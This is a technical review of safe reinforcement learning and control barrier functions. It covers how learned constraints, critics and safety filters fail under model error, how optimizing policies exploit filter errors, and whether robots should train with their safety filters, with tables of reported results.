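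The researchers first tested the learned constraints in four mazes. A planner found the shortest path through the squares that the constraint accepted, and a controller steered the robot along it. The researchers measured the share of time the robot spent in areas that were actually forbidden. They compared CF-KKT with two older methods, ICSDICE and SMODICE, and with a planner given the true constraint. Each table entry gives the share of time in violation, followed by the return. Returns are negative because they penalize distance from the goal, so values closer to zero are better.

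| Maze | True constraint | CF-KKT | ICSDICE | SMODICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1.8%, −58.2 | 4.2%, −55.6 | 17.4%, −45.8 | 17.5%, −47.1 |
| Wide | 3.2%, −70.2 | 8.5%, −68.5 | 20.0%, −63.4 | 22.6%, −58.2 |
| Disk | 0.0%, −48.5 | 8.0%, −48.3 | 14.0%, −47.1 | 18.1%, −46.4 |
| Zigzag | 6.0%, −68.3 | 9.3%, −62.4 | 20.9%, −56.4 | 23.0%, −45.6 |

In all twelve comparisons, the planner with a learned constraint got a better return than the planner with the true one, and violated the true constraint more. Some of the differences are small, and results varied between training runs, but we would expect this pattern if the planner was taking shortcuts through false acceptances. In three of the four mazes, an engineer who saw only the returns would have chosen SMODICE, the constraint that led to the most violations.

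The second test used recorded data to train policies for five simulated walking and running robots, leaving out any step that ended in a state the learned constraint rejected. Over 1,000 steps, the policies trained with CF-KKT violated the hidden true constraint 3 to 74 times on average, depending on the task, compared with 82 to 170 times for those trained with ICSDICE.

Two of these tasks rewarded the robot's forward speed while also limiting it, so the reward pushed the policy toward the limit. With CF-KKT, one of these policies had the fewest violations of the five, at 2.8 per 1,000 steps, and the other had the most, at 74.3. A direct conflict between reward and safety is therefore not enough to predict how often a policy will break the rule. Zhang and colleagues did not compare these policies with one trained on the true constraint, so some violations may have come from policy training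 rather than errors in the constraint.

### Exploited errors or ordinary noise?

Perhaps most of these violations don't involve exploiting errors. A policy that operates close to a limit will often cross it because the constrained quantity fluctuates and training overshoots.

The results for CSPO support this explanation. CSPO changes how training responds to a violation without correcting the critic, yet it shortened recovery on every task. Random sampling adds further violations. Each epoch in those experiments had 20,000 steps, or about 20 full-length episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes has a standard deviation of 6.7. A policy with a true average cost of 23.7, CSPO's final figure on PointGoal, would then appear to exceed the limit of 25 in about 42% of epochs, even if it had no errors to exploit and had stopped changing.

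The critics in the MICE study consistently underestimated cost. Sampling noise doesn't explain this, since it should produce overestimates about as often. Exploitation is one possible cause, and random initialization is another. According to the paper's appendix, a critic that starts from random values is likely to be too low wherever the true cost is high. The paper's main argument applies most directly to methods that pick the action with the lowest estimated cost. CPO and PID Lagrangian adjust the policy gradually, and for them the proof also has to assume that the critic does not overestimate the cost of the policy that training would have produced from the true costs.

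The mazes provide better evidence against the noise explanation. A shortest-path search involves no training that could become unstable, and the same planner and controller produced violations of 6% or less with the true constraint. Those violations happened because the controller sometimes cut corners. The additional violations must therefore come mainly from errors in the learned constraints. The better returns suggest that the planner favored paths that relied on those errors, but they don't measure how strongly. If a constraint wrongly accepts a large part of the maze, almost any path will cross a forbidden area.

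One way to measure how much the search favors errors in the constraint is to compare the planner's path with other paths of similar length that the constraint also accepts. If the planner's path spends more time in forbidden areas than the others do, the search is favoring those errors.

Researchers could pause training just before and just after an update. They would collect one group of states that the update made more common and another that was typical of the old policy, chosen so that the critic predicts the same cost for both. They would then run many episodes from each group and record the actual costs. Suppose the critic predicts a cost of 10 for both groups. If both average 12, the critic's predictions are too low in general, perhaps because of how its training began. If the first group averages 15 and the second 12, the update has moved the policy toward states whose danger the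 critic underestimates more. Thind and colleagues found this kind of gap in their chemical-plant experiments. The MICE study measured the critic's error across various states but did not separate the states this way.

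## What happens to control barrier functions when their model is wrong?

In reinforcement learning, it is hard to tell whether a policy violates a limit because it exploits an error or because its behavior fluctuates. This is easier to study with control barrier functions, because we can calculate where a simple system will end up when the filter's information is wrong.

A control barrier function h assigns a number to every state x. The number is positive inside the specified safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For a vehicle driving toward a wall, h can be the distance left. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the idea to a theorem from the 1940s: a system stays inside the set if h never falls while the system is on the boundary. Some later methods applied that rule everywhere, so a vehicle could never move closer to a wall than it already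 was. The modern condition is weaker:

ḣ ≥ −αh.

Here ḣ is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive constant that sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. With α = 1 per second, the vehicle may approach at up to 10 meters per second when the wall is 10 meters away, at 1 meter per second when it is 1 meter away, and not at all on the boundary. If h falls as fast as permitted, then ḣ = −αh, which gives h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt). This shrinks toward zero but never reaches it, so a system that starts inside the set stays inside.

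To apply the condition, engineers need a model of the system, usually of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u. The action u is the command to the motors, f describes how the system moves by itself, and g describes the effect of the command. At every moment the filter solves a quadratic program, which has a squared objective and linear constraints:

minimize over u: ‖u − k(x)‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x),

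where k(x) is the controller's proposed action. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) uses the same program with a constant α, while Ames and colleagues allow any increasing function of h that is zero at zero.

If the proposed action violates the constraint, the filter replaces it with the closest action that satisfies the constraint. The constraint is then active, so h falls as fast as the filter permits. The filter is itself a small optimizer, and it moves the system toward the boundary even if the controller has no information about the check.

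A function h is a control barrier function only if, in every state, some available action satisfies the condition. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study cases where the optimization problem has no solution because the safety constraint conflicts with the motors' limits. For a vehicle with weak brakes, h therefore has to include the stopping distance, for example h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and b the braking rate.

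The specification then includes an assumption about how strong the brakes are. If they are weaker than the engineers assumed, h can be positive when a crash is already inevitable, as with the heavily loaded delivery robot.

### A wall in the wrong place

Braking makes the calculations longer, so consider a vehicle whose speed the controller sets directly. It starts 10 meters from a wall, but the filter's map puts the wall at 10.2 meters. If x is the distance traveled, then h = 10.2 − x, and with α = 1 per second the filter permits any speed up to 10.2 − x. The controller always commands 12 meters per second, which is more than the filter ever permits. The filter overrides it throughout, and the vehicle's position is

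x(t) = 10.2(1 − e^(−t)).

The vehicle reaches the true limit of 10 meters after about 3.9 seconds, moving at 0.2 meters per second. If the limit is a solid wall, the vehicle hits it gently. If it is a line on the floor, the vehicle creeps across and settles 0.2 meters beyond it. The mathematical guarantee holds the whole time, because the vehicle never leaves the specified safe set. With a more cautious approach rate of α = 0.5, the vehicle still crosses the limit, after 7.9 seconds and at half the speed, and settles in the same place.

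A controller with a target of 8 meters commands a speed of 8 − x, which is always 2.2 meters per second below what the filter permits. The filter therefore never intervenes, and the vehicle stops at 8 meters. It would stop there even if the map showed the wall at 50 meters.

A margin of 0.2 meters corrects the error by changing h to 10.0 − x, but engineers rarely know the error exactly. If they know only that the map is accurate to within 0.2 meters either way, the same margin covers the worst case. However, the vehicle then stops at 9.8 meters if the map is right and at 9.6 meters if the map puts the wall 0.2 meters too close, so in both cases it can't reach a loading point at 9.9 meters.

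The margin also lowers the permitted speed by 0.2 meters per second everywhere. With the wall mapped at 10.2 meters, the margin increases the time the pushing controller takes to reach the 9-meter mark from 2.14 to 2.30 seconds. It doesn't slow the controller with the 8-meter target, so both the mapping error and the margin affect only the controller that pushes against the boundary.

### A vehicle that moves differently from its model

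Suppose the map is correct, but the model omits a moving walkway that carries the vehicle forward at 0.3 meters per second. The filter permits commands up to 10 − x, so under the pushing controller the vehicle moves at 10.3 − x and settles 0.3 meters past the limit. A larger α helps here, because the overshoot is 0.3/α, or 0.1 meters when α = 3.

The filter resists this kind of error because its condition still applies outside the safe set, where h is negative, and requires h to rise. Ames and colleagues point out that the filter therefore drives the system back after noise or modeling errors have pushed it out. On the walkway, the filter eventually commands 0.3 meters per second in reverse, which stops the vehicle from drifting further. The filter doesn't correct for the misplaced wall, because h is still positive between 10 and 10.2 meters.

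*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) proves the general result that, under a persistent but sufficiently small disturbance, the system stays in or returns to a larger set, h ≥ −ε, where ε grows with the disturbance. If the disturbance fades to zero at the boundary, the original set remains safe.

A motor that runs 50% faster than commanded is an example of a fading disturbance. At the wall the permitted command is zero, and 150% of zero is zero, so the vehicle approaches the wall faster but doesn't cross it. This works only if the filter updates its command often. With one update per second, the first command of 10 meters per second would carry the vehicle 15 meters before the next update.

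### Robust barrier functions

A robust barrier function adds a term σ to the condition to allow for error. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, write many published methods in one form:

ḣ − σ ≥ −αh,

where ḣ is now the rate of change that the model predicts. If the unmodeled motion never exceeds a size p, then σ = ‖∇h‖p is large enough to keep the original set safe. For the vehicle, ‖∇h‖ is 1, so the filter subtracts p from the permitted speed. If the engineers assume a bound of p and the walkway moves at speed w, the pushing controller settles at 10 + (w − p)/α meters. With w = 0.3 and α = 1, the correct bound stops the vehicle at the limit. Half the correct bound lets it go 0.15 meters too far, and twice the bound stops it 0.3 meters short.

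Alan and colleagues ran the same comparison on a simulated inverted pendulum, a 2-kilogram weight on top of a one-meter rod. An unknown horizontal force of up to 2 newtons pushed it in alternating directions, and the filter had to keep the pendulum's angle and speed within a safe set. With the filter set to the correct bound on the force, the pendulum stayed inside the set. With half that bound it left the set, and with double the bound it used only a smaller part of it.

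A filter can also have an accurate model but a wrong estimate of the vehicle's position. If the estimate is 0.2 meters behind the true position, the result is the same as with a wall placed 0.2 meters too far away. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) handles such errors with a term σ = γ₁y + γ₂y², where y measures how strongly the commands affect h. The γ₁ part keeps the system inside the original safe set when errors are small, and the γ₂ part limits how far outside that set it can go when they are larger.

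The filter works without a known bound on the error, but engineers need the bound to calculate whether the original set is safe or only a larger set is.

Nanayakkara and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a corridor that extended 1 meter to each side of its center line. The controller followed a path that swung 2 meters to each side, so it repeatedly steered the vehicle toward the edges. The researchers distorted the position estimate so that the vehicle always appeared further inside the corridor than it was. An ordinary barrier function failed at an error level of just 0.1. Robust versions kept the vehicle in the corridor up to a higher threshold, but the most cautious setting, γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, kept it so near the center at that error level that it hardly followed the path.

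Raising γ₁ and γ₂ further isn't always safer. Very large values make the commands change sharply with small changes in position, so an error in the estimate produces a larger error in the command.

When a learned model estimates the position from images, its error varies from place to place. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) bounds the error by Lr + s/√n, where n is the number of training examples within a distance r. The constant L limits how much the correct answer can vary between nearby states, and s reflects the noise in the data. If s is 0.5 meters, the noise term is 0.05 meters with 100 nearby examples and 0.25 meters with four, and there is no bound if there are no nearby examples. According to Nanayakkara and colleagues, measurement-robust methods need the bound in advance, and if it is too large, there may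 be no valid barrier function of this kind.

Each of these guarantees depends on a correct bound. A bound derived from accurate test-track data may still fail on a wet floor, and no bound on position error protects against a stairwell missing from h.

### Critics trained on cautious actions

For some tasks nobody can write a formula for h. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to lift an open bag of candy without spilling it. Their method, LatentCBF, uses a world model to compress each camera image into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarizes the scene. A critic then estimates how far the robot would stay from failure if it took a given action and afterward behaved as safely as possible.

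The filter accepts an action if the critic's score for it is at least a set fraction of the score for the safest action. The filter has no simple optimization problem to solve, so it samples thousands of actions, discards those that fail the test, and picks the remaining action closest to the task policy's proposal.

Nakamura and colleagues found two sources of error in earlier learned filters, one of which is the labels. People mark each image as spilled or not spilled, and a classifier trained on these labels gives nearly the same score to every safe state until a spill is imminent. For the vehicle, this would be like setting h to 1 everywhere before the wall and −1 behind it, so the filter would not slow the vehicle in time. They added a training penalty that makes the score change gradually.

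The other source is the choice of training actions. The critic normally learns from the actions of a safety policy, which may avoid spills by never grasping the bag. But during the task, the filter uses the critic to score actions that grasp and lift it. The researchers therefore had the task policy generate half of the critic's training runs.

To test this change, they had the arm repeat a fixed diagonal lift that spilled the candy every time without a filter. With a critic trained only on the safety policy's actions, the barrier filter let the arm spill in 20% of trials and made its movements erratic. When the critic was trained on both kinds of action, the arm spilled less often and slid the bag along the table instead of lifting it. The 20% figure is rough because the study shows only ten runs per method.

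The researchers also filtered a task policy that had learned from both safe and unsafe demonstrations. They compared LatentCBF with two alternatives: a version trained without the gradual scores, and a switching filter, which hands control to the safety policy whenever the critic's score for the proposed action is too low. They tested each method in 60 trials from three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
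|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier filter without gradual scores | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, so any difference in safety between them was too small for this test to detect. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as 5%. The only clear improvement was in task completion.

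The spills in the fixed-lift test may have come partly from the filter's search exploiting errors in the critic. The arm's commands were set in advance and couldn't adapt to the critic, but the filter searched thousands of actions for the accepted one closest to an unsafe lift. If the critic wrongly accepted a few unsafe lifts, this search would tend to find them. A switching filter would have scored only one proposed action each time. The test doesn't show whether this happened, because its switching filter used the critic trained on both kinds of action.

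### Thresholds that adjust to observed errors

A switching filter usually hands control to the safety policy when the critic's score for the task action falls below a fixed threshold. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) presents ACoFi, a method that adjusts the threshold while the system is running. After each step, ACoFi uses the new observation to calculate an updated score for the action just taken. If the original score was higher, ACoFi records the overestimate. It raises the threshold by an amount that should cover most of the recorded overestimates.

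The user chooses a target error rate, such as 20%. ACoFi adjusts a setting that determines what fraction of past overestimates may exceed its threshold. With a 20% target and the researchers' step size, the setting falls by 4 percentage points whenever a new overestimate exceeds the threshold and rises by 1 point otherwise. These changes balance when the threshold fails in one step out of five. The guarantee is therefore an average over time, and the failures can come in clusters.

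Huriot and colleagues compared ACoFi with a fixed threshold and with the unfiltered task policy. In the first four tests, a simulated car had to reach a goal while avoiding two obstacles, over 16 runs of about 600 steps. The controller steered toward the goal and ignored the obstacles. In some tests, random changes at every step altered the car's speed, steering or both. The fifth test, CarGoal, was a harder driving task with 25 runs of 1,000 steps. The table gives the average number of violating steps per run, with a target error rate of 20%.

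| Test | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same motion as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random speed and steering | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| CarGoal | 287.2 | 140.1 | 36.0 |

ACoFi may have done better in the first four tests partly because it was more cautious overall. It used the safety policy for 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18 for the fixed threshold, and the researchers tried only one fixed threshold. In CarGoal, the two filters used the safety policy about equally often, so ACoFi's advantage there must come from better timing. With either filter, the car reached far fewer goals, about 1.2 per run compared with 5.9 without a filter.

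The larger problem is that the study counts a step as a violation when the learned safety value is too low, whether or not the car hits anything. If the value function rates a dangerous state as safe, the error can cause an accident without adding to the count.

Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) describe a related gap in *AnySafe*, a safety filter that lets a user show the robot an image of a situation to avoid. They calibrate a threshold on a similarity score to detect a chosen share of failures, then apply that threshold to a learned value function. The guarantee covers the similarity score, and extending it to the value function requires assuming that the function's errors are small.

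### When predictions and observations disagree

*When World Models Lie* tests what happens when the world model is wrong. A simulated car using ACoFi entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, and hit an obstacle. A vehicle that can stop at a wall tolerates such an error, but this car could only steer. ACoFi's measure of overestimation stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the original and updated scores both came from a critic trained on the same faulty world model.

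Huriot and colleagues had also varied the car's speed, but randomly around the training value, so the average speed was still correct. A consistent error is harder to detect by comparing the critic with itself.

Another filter, UNISafe, uses several prediction models and treats a state as unsafe when they disagree. It failed in the slippery zone too. The models were all trained on data without a slippery zone, so they made similar wrong predictions.

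The study's own method compares the latent state the world model predicted with the one it infers from the next camera image. It uses recent differences to set a radius around each new prediction, then bases its decision on the lowest safety value within that radius. The differences rose sharply in the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The researchers compared their method with ACoFi, UNISafe and LatentSafe, a switching filter that doesn't adapt. When the world model had only its ordinary errors, the new method had the fewest failures. When the researchers delayed the camera images or changed the world model's time step, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate but often stalled. The new method completed the most tasks safely under those conditions.

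In 480 hardware runs, a real arm repeated recorded attempts to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. Each of the four filters was tested under three conditions, each with 20 attempts that had originally failed and 20 that had succeeded. Under normal conditions, every filter rescued a substantial number of the failed attempts. When the arm jerked the tomato out, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures, while UNISafe and the new method still rescued many. When the camera images were about two-thirds of a second old, the new method rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the other filters.

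These results support checking predictions against observations, but the formal guarantee is weak. With the hardware settings, there is at least a 75% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius in at most 45% of steps over a long run. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may be false once the filter intervenes. The method reacts only after a prediction has failed, so it can't help if the first error is irreversible.

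### Failures without pressure on the boundary

The misplaced wall is harmless unless the controller keeps pushing toward it. The corridor test is similar, since the reference path ran outside the corridor. In such cases, engineers can prevent the violation by moving the target well inside the safe set, even if they never find the error.

A large enough error in the motion model can cause an accident without any such pressure. Suppose the walkway moves at 3 meters per second instead of 0.3, the filter has the wall's position right, and the controller's target is 8 meters. The controller commands 8 − x and the filter permits up to 10 − x, so the filter never intervenes. The vehicle's actual speed is 11 − x. After 2.4 seconds it hits the wall at 1 meter per second, even though the controller has commanded reverse since the 8-meter mark. A margin of less than 2 meters would change nothing, because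 the controller's commands would still satisfy the tighter constraint. The filter would need a margin of 3 meters to stop the vehicle at the wall.

The pendulum's failure was of this kind too. Its controller aimed for the upright position, in the middle of the safe set, but without a filter, a steady force of 2 newtons would have tipped the pendulum to about 55 degrees, past the safe set's limit of about 17 degrees. The filter failed when its bound on that force was too small.

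The filters also failed in the tomato throws, where no controller was responding to them. The arm replayed prerecorded commands, so their missed rescues came from stale images and unexpected motion. The fixed lift of the candy bag was an unsafe request, but it wasn't tuned to the critic's errors either.

Engineers can test whether a failure requires pressure on the boundary by keeping the same error and repeating the run with a target further inside the safe set. This removes the violation in the misplaced-wall example but not in the fast-walkway example. Neither test covers a policy that has learned where its filter permits unsafe actions, and none of these studies trained the task policy with the filter running.

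## Should a policy be trained with its safety filter?

Engineers can add a safety filter to a robot only at deployment, or run it during training as well. If they add it only at deployment, the filter is a held-out check, and the policy has had no chance to learn where the filter is wrong. If they also use it during training, it becomes a built-in check. The policy then learns to work with the filter, but may also come to rely on it or exploit its errors.

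### Adding the filter afterward

A policy trained without its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter rejects. The filter overrides each proposal, the policy repeats it a moment later, and the machine moves in jerks, which control engineers call chattering. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) studied this on a small drone that had to fly a figure eight. The permitted region was 5% smaller than the figure, so a drone that followed the path exactly would have left the region.

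One study compared training without a safety filter to a method that filtered every training action and started each run in a state the filter could keep safe. The method also reduced the reward in proportion to the squared size of each correction the filter made. The highest possible return in simulation was 250.

| Training | Return with the filter | Return without it | Training steps in violation |
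|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 200 | 222 | 83% |
| Free, with a penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 67% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 0.2% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Filtered, correction penalty 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.2% |

Training with the filter raised the return from 200 to as much as 214. A simple penalty for violations achieved most of that gain without the filter, raising the return to 210, and the results had a standard deviation of about 14. In tests on a real drone, the return was 264 after training with neither, 312 with a violation penalty and 316 with the filter. The filter's clearest advantage was safety during training, which matters most when a policy trains on hardware that can break.

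### Policies that depend on their filter

When the researchers removed the filter, the return of the policy with a correction penalty of 1 fell from 214 to 31. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a likely cause, action aliasing. Suppose the filter lets the hospital robot pass a patient at up to 1 meter per second. Whether the policy proposes 1.5 or 12 meters per second, the robot drives at 1 and earns the same reward. Training therefore doesn't favor the milder proposal, and proposing 12 does no harm until somebody switches the filter off.

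Penalizing the filter's corrections lets training distinguish between proposals that the filter would change to the same action. If the filter reduces proposed speeds of 1.5 and 12 to 1, a squared penalty is 0.25 for the first and 121 for the second, so the policy learns to propose speeds close to 1. In the drone experiment, a correction penalty of 10 was enough to keep the average return at 211 without the filter, but the policy still violated the constraints when it flew unfiltered.

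Engineers can also treat the filter as the last step of the policy instead of as part of the environment. The training algorithm then calculates how a small change in the proposal would change the executed action. Markgraf and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, both designs have the same best achievable return, but aliasing interferes more with training when the filter is part of the policy. Above the speed limit, changing the proposal from 12 to 11.9 has no effect on the robot, so the calculated slope is zero and doesn't show how to improve the proposal. With a suitable penalty, this design matched or beat the one that treats the filter as part of the environment in a range of tests.

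In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) measured how much a policy depended on its safety filter, using a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained only with the filter succeeded 98.8% of the time with it and 38.7% without it, below the 51.4% for a policy trained with no safety measures. When the researchers also rewarded the policy for proposing safe actions, it succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter and 92.7% without it.

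The reward accounts for nearly all of this improvement, since a policy trained with the reward but no filter reached 91.9%. Filtering during training helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion. In those tests, when run without the filter, the policy trained with it succeeded 91.7% of the time, compared with 87.6% for the policy trained without it.

A policy's dependence on its filter matters because filters can crash or lose their sensor data. If the filter were unavailable in one run out of ten, the policy trained with only the filter would fail in about 7% of all runs, compared with 1.6% for the policy also trained with the safety reward.

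Only some policies trained with a safety filter come to depend on it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 policies in simulation. In a two-dimensional spacecraft docking task, one group trained with a filter succeeded in 92% of tests with it and 34% without it. Policies trained to balance a pendulum succeeded in every test, with or without the filter. Dependence also varied between policies that differed only in their random starting values. Penalizing policies for filter overrides made dependence less likely, but success in the docking task still fell from 73% to 46% when the filter was removed.

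*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a game between two snakes in which the learner received a large penalty, 100 points, for each action the shield blocked. When run without the shield, all the policies trained with it still did worse than one that had never trained with it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proposes fading the shield out by applying it with a steadily falling probability, so that the policy starts to experience the consequences of its own unsafe choices. This gives up the protection that the shield was meant to provide during training.

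### Why a perfect filter costs no performance

If the filter will always be present, dependence may be acceptable, and the remaining question is how well the filtered policy can perform. The theorem that Oh and colleagues published in October 2025 answers this for a perfect filter. Let Ω* be the largest set of states from which the robot can stay safe forever. In any of these states s, an action is safe if every state it could lead to is also in Ω*. Let A(s) be the set of safe actions, and let φ(s, a) be the action that the filter executes when the policy proposes a. The filter is perfect if:

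- φ(s, a) is in A(s) for every proposal a;
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A(s).

The second condition makes the filter least restrictive, because it never changes a safe action. The proof has three steps:

1. If every run starts in Ω*, the first condition keeps it there whatever the policy proposes. Training is therefore safe from the beginning.
2. Because the filter never changes, the policy faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which proposing a has the consequences of φ(s, a). An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on this one.
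3. Together, the two conditions mean that the filter can output every safe action and nothing else. Choosing the best proposal is then equivalent to choosing the best safe action:

max over all a of [r(s, φ(s, a)) + γE V(s′)] = max over a in A(s) of [r(s, a) + γE V(s′)].

Here r is the reward, V(s′) is the value of the next state, E is an average over possible next states, and γ gives later rewards less weight. The two sides define the best return under the filter and the best return of any safe policy. Each definition has only one solution, so the two returns are equal.

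The guarantee covers the policy and filter together. The robot that proposes 12 meters per second and drives at 1 can be optimal under the theorem, although it would be dangerous without the filter.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car. The first simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to a stop. This filter allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The second used a learned critic and allowed some violations, though fewer than training without a filter. With both filters, the final returns matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered policies.

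### A filter frozen before the task begins

In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues tested filtered training on a harder problem, a touchdown game between four-legged robots. Two robots start at opposite ends of a 5.2 by 3 meter field, and each tries to reach the other's line first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

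The researchers built the filter before training the task policies. A safety policy learned to avoid failure while an adversary learned to cause it, and a critic learned to estimate how close the robot would come to failure. The researchers then froze the filter and ran it in the simulator while the task policies trained against each other and earlier versions of themselves. The task policies received no description of the filter and no penalty for overrides. At deployment, the same filter searches for an acceptable action close to the task policy's proposal and uses the safety policy if it finds none.

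Wu and colleagues also extend the theorem to games. If both players have perfect filters and neither can gain by changing its strategy in the filtered game, neither can gain by switching to another safe strategy in the original game. A perfect filter leaves safe strategies unchanged, so each player could already have chosen any of them in the filtered game.

They compared their method, S2C, with four methods that train without a filter: ending the run after a violation, subtracting a penalty, and the constrained methods CPO and PPO-Lag. They tested each as trained and again with S2C's filter added at deployment, making eight baselines. In a second game, one robot attacked a line while the other defended it until time ran out. Each method played 31,200 simulated matches in each game.

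| Training method | Filter at deployment | Touchdown: wins | Touchdown: safe | Attack and defense: wins | Attack and defense: safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | Yes | 76.5% | 90.0% | 77.5% | 87.9% |
| Early termination | No | 56.0% | 84.2% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Early termination | Yes | 51.3% | 87.6% | 46.0% | 69.1% |
| Penalty | No | 52.8% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 68.9% |
| Penalty | Yes | 53.5% | 89.2% | 41.6% | 76.6% |
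| CPO | No | 37.6% | 65.3% | 22.3% | 46.9% |
| CPO | Yes | 40.5% | 84.3% | 30.6% | 71.4% |
| PPO-Lag | No | 37.2% | 69.1% | 63.0% | 67.6% |
| PPO-Lag | Yes | 44.6% | 91.5% | 49.5% | 75.7% |

Adding the filter at deployment made most of the baselines safer but did little to improve their win rates. In the touchdown game, it changed win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points. In the other game, three of the four baselines won less often with the filter, and the early termination baseline's win rate fell by 22 points with no gain in safety. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe actions, so the filter interrupted them constantly.

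If S2C's policies had learned to exploit the filter's errors, they should have had violations in more matches than filtered policies that had never trained with it. In the touchdown game, S2C had a violation in 10.0% of matches, within the filtered baselines' range of 8.5% to 15.7%. In the other game, it had one in 12.1% of matches, compared with 23.4% to 30.9% for the filtered baselines. This is the strongest evidence so far that a policy can adapt to a check without weakening safety, although about one match in ten still included a violation.

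The researchers also measured exploitability, meaning how badly a policy does against the opponent best suited to beat it. Against S2C, the strongest opponent in the touchdown tournament had a win rate 11 percentage points above its loss rate. Against the baselines, the margin was 54 to 75 points. All the opponents came from the tournament's nine methods, and nobody trained one specifically to beat S2C, so its true exploitability could be higher.

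In the hardware test, a real robot played the attack-and-defense game against a human, with ten trials in each role. S2C achieved its goal in 14 of the 20 trials and stayed safe in 17. The best baseline, early termination, achieved its goal in 11 and stayed safe in 14. These differences could easily be due to chance. None of the baselines tested on hardware had a filter, so the trials can't separate the benefit of training with the filter from the benefit of having one.

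### Filters that change during training

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, published in October, let the filter keep learning while the policy trains. A critic Q estimates the worst harm that would follow an action if the robot then behaved as safely as possible, with values of zero or less counting as safe. A second network replaces the proposal a with a corrected action a′, and training adjusts it to minimize

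‖a′ − a‖² + λ max(0, Q(s, a′) + δ),

where δ is a margin and λ sets the weight on safety. If no action is safe, the formula still favors the least harmful one. In a demonstration, a humanoid robot that received a hard push fell away from boxes representing a person. In simulated walking tests, the robot avoided protected areas in 99.95% of runs and kept 97% of the unfiltered return.

Because the filter learns from new runs, it can correct an error after the policy has exploited it, if the simulator records the harm. But the policy's behavior also determines much of the filter's training data. FAITH therefore keeps old runs in memory and adds runs from a cautious backup policy. Without the backup runs, the share of safe runs in one simple test fell from 100% to an average of 84%. The perfect-filter theorem does not cover this learned, approximate filter, and FAITH has no formal safety guarantee.

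In that simple test, a vehicle on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the center but earned the most reward 2 units away. The researchers also trained policies through a crude barrier filter that ignored the vehicle's limited braking, using approach rates α of 0.5 and 3. Returns closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, calculated exactly | −219.4 | 100% |
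| FAITH | −220.6 | 100% |
| New policy trained through FAITH's frozen filter | −221.1 | 99.98% |
| FAITH without training the policy through the filter | −230.5 | 97.5% |
| FAITH with a quarter of the safety weight | −208.2 | 0.01% |
| Policy trained through the crude filter, α = 0.5 | −241.4 | 99.95% |
| Policy trained through the crude filter, α = 3 | −187.5 | 0% |

The new policy did almost as well with the frozen filter as FAITH did with one that kept learning. It also found hardly any exploitable errors, although the reward pulled it directly toward the boundary. However, the filter had already learned from an earlier policy under the same pull, so its worst errors near the boundary had probably been corrected.

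In their April 2026 study, Chen and colleagues removed the stable stuck points by optimizing the controller and some of the filter's settings together. The optimizer could change the controller's gain, the approach rate α and the weights that decide which correction counts as smallest, but not the function h that defines the safe set. They used simple simulated systems whose motion they knew exactly. With an exact model, any positive α keeps the same set safe, so the optimizer could not loosen the safety rule.

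When the model is wrong, the choice of α can determine whether the system is safe. At 1 unit from the edge, the crude filter with α = 3 permits speeds of up to 3, but the vehicle can stop in time only if its speed is at most about 1.4. An optimizer that compared the two crude filters only on return would pick α = 3, which was never safe.

### When the filter accepts unsafe actions

The third step of the perfect-filter proof also applies to a faulty filter if A(s) is replaced by the set of actions the filter actually lets through. The best policy under the filter is then the best one that uses only those actions, whether or not they are safe. Training therefore rewards unsafe actions that the filter wrongly accepts whenever they improve the score.

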